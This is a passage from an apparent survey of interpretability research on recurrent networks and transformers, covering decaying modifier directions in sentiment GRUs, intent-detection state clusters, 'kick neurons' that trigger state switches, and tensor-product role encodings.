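Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation among the states that followed these modifiers. Words like "not" and words like "extremely" pushed the state to different sides of the plane formed by these directions. The effects then faded, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. "Zero" and "five" acted only in the direction that faded faster, which suits phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", where the modifier matters only for the next word.

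A simple formula captures the idea. The effect of a word $x$ on the sentiment score is approximately

$$\beta(x) + \sum_{p} s_p\,\beta_p(x)$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the word's usual effect, $s_p$ is how far earlier modifiers have pushed the state in direction $p$, and $\beta_p(x)$ is how much such a push alters the effect of $x$. With three directions, a formula of this kind accounted for 98 per cent of the changes in sensitivity that the modifiers caused.

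In an invented example with one direction, "good" has a usual effect of +1 and "bad" has one of −1, while $\beta_1$ is −2 for "good" and +2 for "bad". "Not" pushes the state by 1 and "very" pushes it by −0.5. Each later word multiplies the remaining push by 0.79, which corresponds to a time constant of 4.3 words.

| What comes before the word | Remaining push | Effect of "good" | Effect of "bad" |
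|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| "very" | −0.40 | 1.79 | −1.79 |
| "not" | 0.79 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "not" and one other word | 0.62 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| "not" and two other words | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The same direction and word weights handle both negation and emphasis. Sun and Lu's matrix $A(x)$ describes much the same interaction, but as the effect of "good" on the state after "not".

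A phrase list needs a separate entry for every pair, such as "not good", "not bad" and "very good", and more entries for pairs with words in between. With 400 modifiers and 200 words that express sentiment, adjacent pairs alone would take 80,000 entries. Unlike a ranked list of exact phrases, the account in terms of directions predicts how a known modifier will affect a word that never followed it in training, and how the effect weakens with distance.

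The GRU's state also changed the weight of words at both ends of a review. Its learned starting state acted like "extremely", so it emphasised the opening words. Removing that effect lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 test reviews, while removing two random directions did not lower it. A word's immediate effect was larger than its lasting one and took about 50 words to settle, which gave the final words extra weight. A similar delay might help explain why adding "Terrible" to the end of a text misled the classifiers Donnelly and Roegiest tested, although those were a different kind of network.

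To see how much these effects were worth, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added them one at a time to a classifier based on word counts:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers whose effect fades | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With separate weights for modified words as well | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With effects at the start and end of the review as well | 95.63% | 90.75% |
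| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the additions recovered about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage over word counts. That shows the effects are useful for the task, but it is weak evidence that the GRU works this way, because Zhang and colleagues' linear n-gram classifier was just as accurate. Removing the modifier directions from the GRU's state at every step gave more convincing evidence. The GRU lost its sensitivity to context but still added up the sentiment of individual words.

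### More than two classes

Sentiment classification needs only one line because it has two classes. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the same tools to intent detection, which means recognising what a user wants from a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". They trained small plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests with seven intents in nearly equal numbers.

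Earlier work on text classification suggested that seven classes would need six dimensions. With 20 hidden units, the LSTM needed five dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in its states, and the other two networks needed four. For each request, the network's state followed a path outwards from the starting state, and the paths for each intent ended in a separate cluster. The output weights for an intent pointed almost directly at its cluster. We would expect some alignment of this kind in any accurate network with a linear output layer, so it is little help in explaining how the network reaches its answer.

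A GRU with 16 hidden units had only three stable fixed points for the seven intents, so it can't have been settling into a different fixed point for each intent. This may be because the requests are short and the network has to classify them before its state settles.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a GRU on ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel in which nearly three quarters of the examples have the same intent. Its overall accuracy was 93.7 per cent, but its F1 score was 0.97 for the most common intent and 0 for questions about meals, which had six training examples. Clusters for the common intents were large and well separated, while those for rare intents deteriorated. This kind of map can show whether the states for a rare intent overlap with those of another intent, or form their own cluster while the output weights point in a different direction. Accuracy figures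 don't distinguish these two causes of failure.

### Six units that trigger a switch

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) brought single units back into the explanation with a study of random behaviour, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as the output of a hidden Markov model, which switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. In their simplest case, the model has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, and each state nearly always outputs its own symbol.

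The trained network had only one fixed point, rather than one for each state of the Markov model, and it returned there whenever the noise stopped. With noise, it moved around a closed loop with two slow regions, one for each state. The noise gradually pushed it towards the edge of one slow region, and it then moved quickly and almost predictably to the other.

Six of the network's 150 units started these moves, three for each direction, and Torre and colleagues called them "kick neurons". Silencing them trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. Cutting off the noise to the larger groups of units that feed them also stopped the switching. The loop describes the whole network's behavior, and the six units show which part of the network starts each switch. These were plain networks on an artificial task, so the result doesn't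 show that LSTMs trained on text contain anything similar.

### Multiplying a word by its position

Adding one vector per word can't represent who did what, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests one solution, in which a network multiplies each item, or filler, by a vector for its position, or role, and adds up the results:

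$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in the filler vector $f_i$ by every number in the role vector $r_i$, and $W$ and $b$ map the total to the network's state.

Suppose "cats" is encoded as 2, "dogs" as 3, the subject role as (1, 1) and the object role as (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (5, −1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 1). Half the sum of the two numbers gives the subject, which is 2 in the first sentence and 3 in the second. Neither number stands for "cats" or for "subject", so looking at the two units separately would not reveal the scheme.

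McCoy and colleagues trained ten GRU networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of each network compressed the list into a single vector, and the other half produced the reversed list from that vector. The researchers fitted the formula to these vectors, then gave the second half the formula's vectors instead of the real ones. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the whole output was still correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten networks.

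They also tried defining each letter's role by its left and right neighbours, which describes the list by its trigrams. This did worse, although it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. The networks had apparently stored each letter's position rather than which short sequences the list contained. Reversing a list depends on positions, so this finding may not hold for sentiment.

The method also worked on seven transformer language models. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, the researchers edited the internal vectors to move a word to another place in a sentence or a number to another place in a sum. The model gave the answer that fit the edited input 90.3 per cent of the time on average across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language. Each edit changed every number in the affected vectors.

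These edits are strong evidence that the models use something close to this structure. They don't show how a network produces it, and the researchers have to guess the roles in advance. But for most networks, the formula also worked on pairs of letter and position that the researchers left out when fitting it, such as "C" in third place. That would be hard to explain if each pair had its own unrelated code.

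### Units and directions in transformers

Research on n-grams in transformers has studied both single units and directions. Voita and colleagues reported in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) that many units in the early layers of the OPT language models respond to particular words or n-grams. Other researchers look for directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The skip-gram rules of Friedman and colleagues describe directions of this kind, so rules about phrases don't have to describe single units.

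The directions also depend on the method. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different features, even when the features as a whole cover much the same space. They recommend treating the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis, and checking whether the rest of the network can do a selective unit's job without it, or whether a few of the units in a wider pattern are enough.

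Some single units, such as the number units and the kick neurons, have done well in causal tests. Accounts based on many units cover more of the network's ordinary behaviour, since the line attractor applies to every word of a review and the modifier directions apply to hundreds of modifiers. But they are harder to state as rules. A person can easily apply "if the subject is plural, this unit is strongly negative until the verb", but predicting the GRU's output for a review requires several weights for every word and a running record of modifiers whose effects fade.

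The Italian agreement models show why one might want to describe a network by both units and directions. Some of them stored singular and plural in one unit. In terms of units, this is a different solution from using a separate unit for each, but in terms of directions the two are nearly the same, because the difference between the two specialised units plays the same role as the single unit. However, an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so explaining how the models keep the grammatical number until the verb still requires looking at the units.
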